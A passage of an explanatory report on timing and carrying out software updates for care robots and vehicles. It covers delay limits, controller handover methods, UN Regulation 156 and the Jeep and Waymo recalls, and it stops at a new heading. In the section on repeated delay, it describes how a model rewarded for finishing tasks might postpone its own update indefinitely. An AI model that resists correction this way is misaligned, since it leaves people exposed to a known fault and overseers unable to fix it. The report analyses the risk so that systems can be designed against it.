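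The robot does not need precise figures to use this result. In the example, *a* would have to be about ten thousand times its normal value before switching in mid-air became better than finishing the transfer. The robot could follow a fixed rule of finishing the transfer unless a slip sensor detects movement, in which case it would set the patient down. The rule would still depend on a reliable sensor, preferably one whose readings the faulty model doesn't interpret.

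### Updating between tasks

If the update had arrived a minute earlier, before the robot took the patient's weight, switching would have carried almost no risk. A robot should therefore check for a waiting update before it starts any task it can't safely interrupt.

Some household robots follow a simpler version of this rule. Vorwerk's robot vacuum must be at its base for an over-the-air update, according to a company help page. If the owner starts the update elsewhere, it fails with a message that the software does not fit the model, and the owner has to put the vacuum on the base and try again. The message is confusing, but the design is sound. The robot doesn't need to estimate *s*(*t*) because it updates only where switching is known to be safe.

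A care robot could activate an update at its charging dock, when it isn't holding a patient. This works only if the robot docks often enough. A robot vacuum that never returns to its dock will keep its old software, which rarely endangers anyone, but a care robot that works through the day might go from patient to patient with a dangerous fault. Some medical devices give continuous therapy, so they have no pause in which to activate an update.

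### How repeated delay becomes refusal

A short wait adds little risk, even across a large fleet. If 10,000 care robots all received the update halfway through a lift, running the old version for another 25 seconds would cause an expected 0.045 extra injuries in total. Switching them all mid-lift would injure an expected 500 or so patients.

Delaying the update for days adds risk with every lift, because the old version causes 9 more injuries per million full lifts than the new one. A hospital with one robot doing 20 lifts a day could expect one extra injury in about 15 years of delay. Across the 10,000 robots, delay would cause 1.8 extra injuries a day, a total that the manufacturer can see but a single hospital can't.

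The formula also leaves out the value of getting work done. Suppose the update takes the robot out of service for half an hour, and the hospital considers this as bad as an injury risk of 900 per million, because a patient may have to wait or nurses may have to lift her by hand. One more lift on the old version adds a risk of 9 per million, so someone who compares the two before each lift will postpone the update every time.

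After 100 lifts, or five days, the delay has done as much harm as installing the update would have done. After 30 days it has done six times as much, and the hospital still has to install the update. Each postponement looked justified because installing the update would do 100 times as much harm as delaying it by one lift. But postponing only moved the harm of installation to another day, so it was a mistake to count that harm as avoided.

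A nurse, a hospital manager or an embodied model could make this mistake. A model may be more prone to it if its training rewarded finishing tasks but not installing updates. The update can end up being refused without anyone intending it, and no single decision in the log would look like a refusal.

Postponing an update makes sense if activating it later would carry less risk. If the robot is idle at night, an update then might carry the equivalent of a 50 per million risk instead of 900. Waiting until tonight is worthwhile because it avoids 850 per million and adds at most 180 from running the old version. Waiting until tomorrow night adds another 180 without reducing the update's risk any further.

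### Setting a delay limit

A delay limit would end this cycle. In the example, 24 hours would be a sensible limit because it includes one quiet night. If the fault were ten times as likely, a full day's delay would add about 2,000 per million, more than the 850 it saved, so the limit should be shorter. If the robot's grip is already slipping, the limit should be only the time it takes to set the patient down.

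The authorised updater should set the limit, because it receives fault reports from the whole fleet and can best estimate *a* and *b*. The people on the ward can better judge *s*(*t*), so they should be free to choose any moment before the limit. The running model can also help find a good moment, but because of the fault, it shouldn't be able to extend the limit.

The manufacturer could misuse its power to set these limits. It might set very short limits to reduce its own liability, leaving hospitals to deal with the interruptions, or long ones to avoid complaints. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring the manufacturer to publish the fault rate and the reasoning behind each limit.

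The clock should start when the robot receives the update and keep running from one task to the next, because a clock that restarted with every lift would let the robot postpone the update indefinitely. A newer update should not restart it either, unless the updater withdraws the old one. The robot should not begin a lift that it may not have time to finish before the deadline. If a lift runs past the deadline, the robot still has to set the patient down before it activates the update.

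An operating restriction can reduce the harm while the robot waits for an update. If the fault appears mainly with wet sleeves, the manufacturer could tell robots not to lift patients in wet clothing until they have the update. A ban on all new lifts would remove more of the risk, but nurses would have to do the lifting. On the figures above, the hospital considers half an hour without the robot five times as bad as a day with the rare fault, so a total ban would do more harm than good unless grips had begun to slip across the fleet.

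A restriction also gives the operator a reason to install the update soon, as when a hospital's robot can't lift certain patients until it is updated. The hospital would have little reason to interrupt a robot that worked normally on the old version.

### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act allows

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software that businesses supply on the EU market. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other obligations apply from 11 December 2027.

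Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* reproduces the rule that manufacturers must be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates. Where applicable, products must install these automatically by default, within an "appropriate timeframe". Under the same rule, users must be notified of available updates and be able to postpone them temporarily or easily opt out of automatic installation. According to *User Control*, an unofficial guide to the Act, the product's instructions must also explain how to turn off automatic security updates.

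The rule applies to only some updates. The Act would normally cover a household robot with a data connection, but medical devices and type-approved road vehicles are exempt because they have their own laws. A patient-lifting robot sold as a medical device would be exempt, for example. The rule also concerns vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit, so it would not cover a retrained model that only makes the robot grip more gently.

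Within its scope, the Act protects the user's right to delay an update, and the opt-out is close to a right to refuse. The update rule does not define "temporarily" in hours or days. That may be reasonable for a product whose owner bears most of the risk, but the person a robot is holding is often not its owner. A manufacturer could still set a delay limit and restrict the robot's riskier functions after that. The rule does not settle whether it may do so when the owner has opted out.

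## Replacing a controller while the machine is moving

The risk of a switch depends partly on when it happens and partly on how the robot carries it out. The new version may send the motors a very different command from the last one. It may start without the old version's memory, such as a running estimate of the force needed to hold the patient. The two versions may also track progress differently. Suppose the old version records "lift finished" when the patient clears the bed, while the new one uses the same words to mean she is sitting in the wheelchair. The new version could read the record and let go of her in mid-air.

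Control engineers solved much of the first problem long ago for conventional controllers. Their methods carry over only partly to learned models.

### Starting from the old controller's output

Many motor controllers add two terms, one proportional to the current error and another, the integral, that accumulates past errors. The integral lets an arm hold a steady weight because it grows until the motor supplies the torque the weight requires.

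In an illustrative case, one joint needs 60 newton-metres of torque to hold the patient and sits 0.01 radians below its target. The old controller multiplies the error by 1,000, which gives 10 newton-metres, and its integral supplies the other 50. The new controller is gentler and multiplies the error by 600, which gives only 6. Its first command depends on the starting value of its integral:

| Starting value of the new integral | First torque command | Change from the old command |
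|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 | −54 |
| Copied from the old controller (50) | 56 | −4 |
| Calculated to match the old output (54) | 60 | 0 |

If the new controller starts with an integral of zero, the arm loses nine-tenths of its torque and drops. The integral would build up again only as the patient fell. Copying the old integral is much better, but it still causes a small jolt because the two controllers split the torque differently between their terms. The best method is to subtract the new controller's other terms from the old output, which gives a starting integral of 60 − 6 = 54 and keeps the torque unchanged at the switch. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

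Controllers with more memory need more calculation. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) describes two controllers that run in parallel. At the switch, software sets the incoming controller's internal state so that the past inputs and outputs implied by that state match the turbine's real ones as closely as possible. *A decentralized scalable approach to voltage control of DC islanded microgrids* (2015) adds a precaution for power networks. The new controller's signal first tracks the old one's, and the switch happens only once the two are similar. A robot could do the same at the end of a shadow run.

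Changing a running controller's parameters can also cause a jolt. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) lists this as a cause of jumps, along with switching controllers. Its guidelines are for a steady machine, although engineers can extend them to a moving one. A care robot that has to switch with a patient in its arms should therefore probably hold still first.

Bumpless transfer also preserves the fault for a moment. If the old version is gripping with 90 newtons when 60 would be right, the new version starts at 90 and has to reduce the force. The manufacturer must choose how quickly, since a slow change prolongs the excessive grip and a fast one can cause the jolt that bumpless transfer is meant to prevent.

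### Why two stable controllers can be unstable together

Switching controllers can make a machine unstable even without a jump in the command. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) notes that switching between stable systems can produce an unstable one.

In a toy example, controller A removes any position error in one step but turns each unit of speed error into two units of position error. Controller B does the reverse: it removes any speed error but turns each unit of position error into two units of speed error. Either controller alone eliminates all error within two steps. But if the robot alternates between them at every step, starting with A, a speed error of 1 becomes a position error of 2, then a speed error of 4, then a position error of 8.

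Letting each controller run for at least two steps would have prevented this. The time between switches is called the dwell time. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2013) gives the intuition that each switch adds energy, which needs time to dissipate before the next switch.

Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that the switching only has to be slow on average. Their condition limits the number of switches *N* in any period of length *t*:

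*N* ≤ *N*₀ + *t*/*τ*

Here *τ* is the average dwell time, and *N*₀ allows for an occasional burst of faster switching. To find how large *τ* must be, give each controller its own energy-like measure of error. While a controller runs, its measure shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2*λt*). At a switch, the robot starts using the other controller's measure, which may be up to *μ* times larger for the same physical state. After *N* switches, the error measure is therefore at most *μ*^*N* · e^(−2*λt*) times its original value. Substituting the limit on *N* shows that this shrinks to zero if

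*τ* > ln *μ* / (2*λ*)

For example, if *λ* is 1 per second and *μ* is 10, an average of more than 1.15 seconds between switches is enough to guarantee stability. Faster switching may also be stable, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Engineers can't assume that a gap that is safe as a minimum is also safe as an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024) give a counterexample in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*.

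A single update involves one switch, so dwell time matters only if the robot switches back and forth between controllers. That could happen if a monitor rolls back the update whenever the grip reading worsens and tries it again whenever the reading improves. Hespanha and Morse analyse a rule that reduces this repeated switching by changing controllers only when another scores better by a set margin.

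A strict minimum dwell time can force the robot to keep a failing controller, and Hespanha and Morse warn that in nonlinear systems the error may grow without limit before the time is up. Requiring only an average dwell time allows one immediate rollback. The robot could then stay on the old version until it has set the patient down, which would easily satisfy the condition if both versions were stable. The theorem assumes this stability, which manufacturers can rarely prove for a learned policy.

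### Waiting until nothing is half finished

The computer scientists Kramer and Magee (1990), in *The evolving philosophers problem*, looked for general rules for changing one component of a program while the others keep running and exchanging messages. Their central condition is that the component be quiescent, meaning that it has no unfinished exchange with any other component and none will begin until the change is complete. To make it quiescent, the neighbouring components finish the exchanges they have started and hold back new requests.

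In the patient lift, the planner has sent the action policy a request to move the patient to the wheelchair and is waiting for it to report success. Neither is quiescent until the transfer ends, so waiting for quiescence would delay the update until the patient is seated. The motor controller, however, finishes an exchange every millisecond and can be quiescent between cycles while the arms hold the patient's full weight. Quiescent software is therefore not evidence that the robot is in a safe state.

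El Yaacoub and colleagues built a scheduler, NeRTA, that installs updates in the short gaps between jobs in a drone's low-level control loop. After each job, it calculates the earliest the next could start and installs an update only if it will finish before then, so the update doesn't delay any control task. In the open-source autopilot they used, no gap was longer than 3 milliseconds. They made room for larger updates by slightly lowering the loop's frequency and leaving less critical tasks out of the calculation. Together, these changes increased the available time by more than 150%. NeRTA deals only with timing, so engineers still need a separate method for transferring the old controller's memory.

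### A trusted controller in reserve

None of these methods helps if the new controller is bad. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, limits the damage. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture's original purposes included testing new controllers on safety-critical machines and updating controllers during operation. Simplex combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe, a simple safety controller, and a monitor that selects which one runs the machine.

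Engineers first calculate a region of states from which the safety controller can always recover. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the region as an ellipsoid, which reduces the monitor's job to evaluating a formula. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety controller can recover whenever

(*tilt*/10)² + (*speed*/20)² < 1

where *tilt* is how far the patient has tipped, in degrees, and *speed* is how fast she is tipping, in degrees per second. At 6 degrees and 12 degrees per second, the sum is 0.72, and the new version may continue. At 8 and 14 the sum is 1.13, and recovery is no longer certain. The monitor has to hand control to the safety controller before the sum reaches 1.

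The safety controller has to suit the situation, but it doesn't have to finish the job. If a care robot is lifting a patient, the controller might only hold her steady and lower her onto the nearest surface. Many safety controllers just halt the machine, which would leave her suspended.

The guarantee also requires the safety controller and the monitor to run correctly in every control cycle. A manufacturer should therefore avoid replacing either one in the same update as the model they protect the patient from.

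When the safety controller takes over, the switch is sudden. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) warns that this could be a problem for devices sensitive to minute changes in control, such as pacemakers, and proposes blending the two controllers' outputs with adjustable weights. In the traditional design, the safety controller then stays in charge permanently, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), which instead lets a neural controller return and retrains it during operation to make it safer. After a failed update, keeping the safety controller in charge seems better, because retraining during operation would leave the robot running a model that the manufacturer had neither signed nor tested.

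Simplex suits learned policies in that nobody has to prove anything about the network, but its other two parts are harder to provide. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) stresses that engineers must be able to separate safe states from unsafe ones. They can do this for a vehicle and its distance from obstacles. It is harder for a patient, whose body and clothing move and whose condition may appear only in camera images, for which nobody has a formula like the one above. Manufacturers also often use a learned policy because they couldn't write a conventional controller for the task, so they may have no proven one to keep in reserve.

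*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the backup controller's plans while the machine is running, so nobody has to verify that controller in advance. In one case study, neural networks provably avoided collisions between F-16 aircraft even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands. The checks still have to predict movement, which is much easier for an aircraft than for a sleeve slipping through a gripper. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) still relied on a verified safe controller as the fallback.

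### Swapping the control law in a running loop

LITHE, the system Lim and Clites tested on a one-joint arm, can replace the code of a motor controller that runs 1,000 times a second. LITHE runs on a small computer and expansion board costing about $250. The computer has four processor cores, one of which runs only the control loop.

1. A program on another core compiles the new control law and loads it into memory, while the old one continues to drive the motor.
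2. When the new code is ready, the loader sets a flag.
3. The control loop checks the flag at the end of each cycle. If it finds the flag set, it changes the address of the code it will run next, which takes a single processor instruction.
4. The loop passes the old code back to the other core, which removes it from memory.

The control loop, which runs one cycle every 1,000 microseconds, missed no deadlines. It did not wait for compilation, which took about 2.5 seconds. While LITHE was compiling and swapping controllers on the arm, handing over a command took at most 57.6 microseconds, and cycles started at most 0.8 microseconds off schedule. In separate five-minute stress tests, these maximums were 98.3 and 3.1 microseconds.

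LITHE keeps the controller's accumulated errors and filtered speeds in a shared block of memory that survives the swap. As the torque example showed, copied memory can still cause a jolt if the new controller uses it differently. Lim and Clites also acknowledge that switching to a controller that needs entirely new kinds of memory remains a challenge. LITHE keeps a short history of recent data for estimating starting values, but the history's fixed size limits how smooth the change can be.

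The system doesn't check whether the new control law is stable or safe. In the demonstration, a language model wrote the controllers. It first installed two test controllers that applied a constant torque to see where the arm would settle, then used the results to write a better one. The arm's average tracking error fell from 71.7 degrees to 43.0, and later to 18.9. The experiment is reasonable on a 3D-printed arm, but nobody should try it on an arm supporting a patient. Lim and Clites recommend hardware limits on torque and speed, and a separate watchdog circuit in case the operating system crashes. Their results show that the swap can be almost instantaneous, so most of the remaining risk comes from what the new controller does afterward.

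### Handing over between large learned models

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model usually plans a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, then uses new camera images to plan the next one. The end of a chunk is a natural time to change models. *VLA Handover* (Nishio, 2026) tested a setup in which a chunk ended every half second.

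Even when the model stays the same, a robot can jolt as it moves from one chunk of planned actions to the next. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm whose current chunk goes above an obstacle while the next goes below it. Jumping between the two plans causes a violent acceleration. Averaging them makes the movement less abrupt but may send the arm towards the obstacle. This is also a reason to be careful about blending an old version's commands with a new one's.

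Black and colleagues solve this by making the new chunk fit the old one. Suppose each chunk has 16 actions, and the robot carries out four of them while the model computes the next chunk. The method sets the first four actions of the new chunk to match those four. It steers the next seven towards the old plan, each less strongly than the one before, and leaves the last five free. This worked on real two-armed robots with delays of more than 300 milliseconds, even when they were lighting a match.

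The same method could provide a kind of bumpless transfer between versions, with the new model completing a chunk that the old one began. This is an inference, since each model in the experiments continued its own plan. Both versions would need the same action format, and the method would have to support the new model's type.

A new model can run smoothly for the first second and still fail to finish the job. There seems to be no published test of replacing one version of a vision-language-action model with its successor during a task. The closest is Nishio's study, in which a simulated robot started each task with a small model and switched to a larger, better one when a monitor predicted failure.

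The switch worked best when the arm first opened its gripper, rose and returned to its starting posture. Across four sets of tasks, this reset raised the overall success rate by 5.4 to 15.2 percentage points compared with switching without it. A care robot carrying a patient would have to set the patient down before resetting this way.

Switching also made some attempts fail that would have succeeded. In one comparison, the robot switched at a fixed time regardless of how the task was going. Of the 97 attempts it handed over that the small model would have completed, 25 failed, even though the larger model succeeded 96.8% of the time when it controlled the robot from the start. Some of the 25 may have run out of time, because the reset counted towards the limit. Switching very late brought no benefit, with a success rate of 83.6% compared with 83.8% for the small model alone. On the longest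 tasks, the larger model completed only 49% of the attempts it took over.

*Causeway* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such failures. The researchers kept the same model but changed its instruction during or after another task. Three models that could do the new task from the usual starting position succeeded only 3% to 26% of the time after the change. As the hand approached an object, the new instruction's effect on the robot's movements fell by a factor of ten to a hundred. The researchers call the states in which the robot gets stuck "task islands".

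Placing the hand in a position taken from demonstrations of the new task usually restored the model's normal success rate, provided the first task hadn't disturbed the scene. A method that steers the model back to such a position raised success to between 47% and 65%. A new version of a model might get stuck in the same way if the old version leaves the robot in a posture that the new version's training never covered. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by also training the new version on lifts that the old version left half-finished.

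### An explicit record of the task

The old network's internal memory is of little use to the new one. It consists of thousands of numbers whose meaning depends on how that network was trained, and even retraining on the same data would usually give them different meanings. Some action policies keep no such memory and plan each chunk of movement from the current images, instruction and joint positions. But these inputs can't show everything that matters, such as whether the patient said her left shoulder hurts, so something outside the network has to record that information.

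For the patient lift, the record might include:

- the current instruction and any operating restrictions
- the steps completed so far, with the sensor reading that confirms each one
- the measured load on each arm and the points where it touches the patient
- the last motor commands and the unused part of the current chunk
- facts that the cameras can no longer confirm, such as a wheelchair brake hidden behind the bed

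Measurements are safer than labels in the record passed to the new version, because both versions will interpret "zero load on both arms" the same way but may interpret "lift finished" differently. Where possible, fixed software should take the readings directly from the sensors, so that the old model's mistakes don't reach the new one through the record. Before the switch, the same software can compare the record with fresh readings. If they differ, the robot should set the patient down before it switches.

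A model can use the record only if it was trained on records in the same format. The manufacturer therefore has to choose the format before it trains the first version, and make sure later versions can read it.

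## How road vehicles are updated

Carmakers seldom have to replace a controller while a car is moving, because the car can park first. Road vehicles are therefore a good test of the simple policy of downloading updates at any time but activating them only when the machine is parked. This policy removes most of the danger of installation, but it does not protect against a faulty new version, or during the weeks when a known hazard has no fix.

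### From download to restart

An over-the-air update reaches the car through a mobile network or home Wi-Fi, often while someone is driving. The car can receive the file, store it and check its signatures, for example with Uptane, without affecting the driving.

The next step depends on the memory of the computer that needs the update. A computer with two memory slots can run the current version from one while it writes the new version to the other. To activate the update, the computer restarts from the second slot. If the new version doesn't start properly, the computer restarts from the first slot, which still holds the old version.

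A computer with only one slot has to erase the old version before writing the new one. It can't do its normal job in the meantime, and if the update stops halfway, it may have no working software. A second slot costs extra, so a manufacturer may not give one to every small computer in the car.

Before activating an update, the car checks conditions such as whether it is parked and how charged its battery is. It may ask the owner to confirm, or to choose a time such as the middle of the night. After restarting, it checks that the new software is running and reports the result.

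### What UN Regulation 156 requires

The main international rules for these steps are in UN Regulation 156, published in Spanish as UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021). UNECE is the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the forum that writes vehicle regulations. For over-the-air updates, the main requirements are:

- After a failed or interrupted update, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or go into a safe state.
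- The update may start only if the vehicle has enough power to finish it, including the power to restore the old version or reach a safe state.
- If the update could affect safety, technical means must ensure that the vehicle is in a state where it can install the update safely.
- If driving during the update may be unsafe, the manufacturer must show how it will prevent driving. It must also show how it will keep the driver from using any function that would endanger the vehicle or the update.
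- Before the update, the manufacturer must be able to tell the user its purpose, what it changes, how long it should take and which functions will be unavailable. Afterwards, it must tell the user whether the update succeeded.

The regulation lets manufacturers allow updates during driving, but they must show how they will check that the updates don't affect safety. This seems sensible, since new software for the radio is very different from new software for the brakes. A care robot could likewise accept an update to its speech system while lifting someone, but not one to its motor controller.

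An update that needs a skilled person to finish it, for instance by recalibrating a sensor, may proceed only when such a person is present or in control of the process. The same rule would suit a robot whose cameras need recalibrating before it can judge distances with the new software.

The regulation leaves manufacturers to decide which vehicle state is safe enough for an update, and a poor choice could create a new hazard. Suppose a driver in a traffic jam accepts an update by mistake, and the car checks only that its speed is zero. The installation would begin, and the rule against driving during installation would keep the car in its lane after traffic started moving.

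An approval authority must test a sample vehicle and assess the manufacturer's update procedures. Its certificate for those procedures lasts at most three years. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from VCA, the British vehicle approval agency, the regulation began to apply to some new vehicle types in the EU in July 2022. Since 7 July 2026 it has also covered new complete vehicles there whose manufacturers use updates to change their approved characteristics after registration.

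Recent work on the regulation has largely concerned record-keeping. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* lists several 2026 documents about the identification numbers that link a vehicle's software to its safety approvals. One question, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, is which approved systems need a number when a manufacturer updates cars already on the road. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. Hospitals could use similar numbers to find out which of their robots still run a version with a known fault.

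### Who has to agree

Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to inform the user about an update but not to get the user's consent. It sets no limit on how long a driver may postpone an update, and the Cyber Resilience Act's right to postpone doesn't apply to type-approved vehicles. The manufacturer can therefore ask for permission every time or install updates automatically whenever the car is parked.

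The regulation's definition of a user covers the driver, the owner, fleet and manufacturer staff, and authorised technicians. A passenger in a robotaxi is none of these. The operator could therefore meet the duty to inform users by telling only its own employees, even if the update changed how the car would drive the passenger home. Much the same would apply to a patient being carried by a care robot, because the hospital or its staff would be the users.

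Leaving passengers out of the decision is reasonable for routine updates, since few of them could judge one. It is harder to defend when an update or restriction changes a trip already under way. The passenger then needs to know why the car is leaving its route and where it will stop, even if she has no say in the software.

### New rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must run audited safety management systems throughout the product's life, and monitor and report its performance on the road. The vehicles must also record safety-relevant data.

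These duties matter for updates because some faults appear only after activation. If a new version brakes too late at one kind of junction, the recorded data can show it if someone compares the old and new versions. The rules are to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). That date is consistent with the end of the objection period for the draft UN regulation on automated driving, which falls in the same month.

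China helped to write the global rules and is preparing its own mandatory standard. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard will add more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems and strengthen user training to prevent misuse. A Level 3 system drives itself but may ask a person to take over, while a Level 4 system doesn't need a person to do so within the area and conditions it was designed for.

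王 (2026) reported in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that by late June the standard had been drafted and was awaiting approval. More than 60% of new cars in China already have advanced driver assistance. Driver training is especially relevant to updates, because a driver who learned the limits of one version may wrongly expect the next version to have the same limits.

### The Jeep update that could cut the power

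In October 2025, owners of the Jeep Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, began reporting that their cars had lost drive power. The manufacturer, FCA US, linked the problem to an over-the-air update and described the fault in a filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025). The update could leave communication incomplete between the telematics module, which handles the car's outside connections, and the hybrid control processor. The processor might then reset, and a reset on the road could cut drive power without warning.

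The recall covered 24,238 vehicles. FCA US received its first reports on 10 October and opened an investigation on 14 October. That day NHTSA called to say it had more than 200 complaints. By then FCA US had 111 customer assistance records, 69 field reports and 55 other service records that might relate to the fault, though some may describe the same cars. It knew of no accidents or injuries. On 16 October it decided that the cars had a safety defect.

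Waiting until a car is parked would not have prevented this, because a Jeep's processor could still reset on the road after the update was installed in a driveway. In the formula for when to switch, parking reduces *s*(*t*), the risk of the switch itself. It doesn't change *b*, the new version's rate of harm, which was probably higher here than the old version's.

The rollback required by Regulation 156 might not have helped either. The United States does not apply the regulation, but a manufacturer elsewhere could comply with it and still have the same problem. The regulation requires a vehicle to be able to recover from an update that fails or is interrupted, but an update like the Jeep one could install successfully and cause trouble afterwards. To handle such cases, the manufacturer has to monitor cars after activation and be able to order a rollback. The car should also wait until it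 is parked before rolling back, because a rollback also changes the software.

The recall report lists the telematics module's software as the component involved. Someone judging the update by the part it changed might reasonably have thought it low risk, because the module doesn't drive the wheels. A care robot could have the same weakness if a change to its network software could reset the motor controller. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a process for finding such dependencies, which helps but can't guarantee that they find them all.

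FCA US had no final remedy when it filed the report. To prevent the loss of power until a permanent repair was ready, it changed what it called the "backend policy", presumably a setting on its servers. Dealers also had to stop selling the affected vehicles, according to FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025).

### Does the Jeep case support refusing updates?

The recall covered only cars that had received the update, so an owner who never installed it avoided the fault. This is weak support for letting people or machines refuse updates, because the owner would have had no way of knowing that this update was worse than the last one. An owner who made a habit of refusing would also have missed every update that fixed a real hazard.

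The case is better evidence for updating a fleet in stages, where the manufacturer gives the new version to a small part of the fleet first. Suppose a faulty update makes 1% of cars lose power on the first day, and one power loss in 100 injures someone. If 24,000 cars receive it together, on average 240 lose power and 2.4 people are injured. If 300 cars receive it first, on average three lose power and 0.03 people are injured, and the manufacturer still has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one power loss.

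The other cars have to run the old version for another day. If the hazard that the update fixes injures one person per million cars each day, the delay adds about 0.024 injuries. On these figures, holding back most of the fleet for a day is worthwhile if the chance that the update is this bad is more than about 1%. If the old version is much more dangerous, the manufacturer may have to update every car immediately or restrict the cars while it tests the update.

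A first group is useful only if someone acts on its reports before the next group receives the update. FCA US opened its investigation four days after the first reports, so a one-day wait might have been too short. It would also help if the first group drove in varied conditions, because 300 cars in a warm, flat city would reveal little about faults that appear on icy hills.

### Waymo restricts first and updates later

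Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns all the vehicles in its recalls, so it can change them without asking private owners. It still needs time to write and test fixes, and its 2026 recalls show what it did while it prepared them.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo barred all 3,791 affected vehicles from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and map changes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

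A second problem involved freeway construction zones. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures to improve how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day until it had found and addressed the causes.

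The software update took longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows that Waymo's safety board decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and the company began updating the cars on 16 June. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and all the driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

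The restriction had therefore been in place for four weeks before the first car received the fix. It reduced the danger without anyone having to know exactly what was wrong with the software. It also removed the pressure to release a poorly tested version, but people who would have used the freeway had slower trips or could not travel at all.

The events of April and May also show that it is hard to know when to lift a restriction. Waymo had tied the first restriction to specific measures, and a similar problem appeared in another city within a month. A better condition for lifting a restriction might be evidence that the cars now handle the hazard, such as a set number of simulated and supervised encounters without an error.

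In November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one of which concerned people directing traffic by hand. A car had followed a police officer's directions and then was in a collision after something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this problem on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

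The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California's motor vehicle department barred the cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country. Each recall appears to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, the lane problem still had no software remedy.

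| Hazard in 2026 | Operating restriction | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded faster roads | 20 April, the day of the incident | Still in development on 6 May |
| Freeway construction zones | 19 May, the day after seven incidents | Installed 16 to 29 June |
| People directing traffic by hand | None reported | Finished 6 November |
| Closed freeway lanes | November, by the regulator and then by Waymo | None by 30 November |

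California's order also shows that an organization can have the power to restrict a machine without being able to update it. The department could not have written a better driving model, but it only needed to identify where the cars were dangerous and keep them away from those places.

The November incidents closely resemble those that led to the June update, which may have fixed only the causes Waymo had found. Waymo's update for school buses may not have fully worked either. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that all the affected cars already had new software to stop them from driving on while a school bus's lights were still flashing. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo deployed this update, and that NHTSA is now investigating whether it failed. A fleet that has accepted every update may still have the hazard, so the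 restriction should end only when there is evidence that the fix works.

### Cars that are already carrying passengers

Some Waymo cars may have been carrying passengers on freeways when the company ordered them off. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Elliot Slade, who was riding in one of the cars involved in the Bay Area incidents. Waymo's recall reports give the dates of the restrictions but not what happened to trips in progress.

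A car on a freeway could apply such an order by finishing its planned freeway trip, by leaving at the next exit and continuing on ordinary streets, or by stopping as soon as it can. Stopping would usually be the worst choice, because standing in a live lane or on a narrow shoulder is dangerous.

The November figures give a rough estimate of how much risk the first two options add. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about 0.28 a day across the fleet. If every car already on a freeway needed up to 20 more minutes to leave, that would add at most about 0.004 expected incidents, or one chance in 260. This assumes that incidents are spread evenly through the day, which may be wrong because much roadwork happens at night. At the same rate, leaving the fleet on the freeways for another four weeks would have led to about eight more incidents.

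An order like this should therefore reach every car quickly, but each car can take a few minutes to comply. Leaving at the next exit seems the best default. A car close to its destination might finish the trip instead, unless it is heading towards a known closure. The operator should write these rules into the order.

A full software update is easier to time. A robotaxi is empty between trips and has to charge, so it can activate the update at a depot. The operator can also stop assigning it passengers as a deadline approaches. This is an inference from how such a fleet works, since the recall reports don't describe where or when Waymo's cars installed the new software.

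### What carries over to robots

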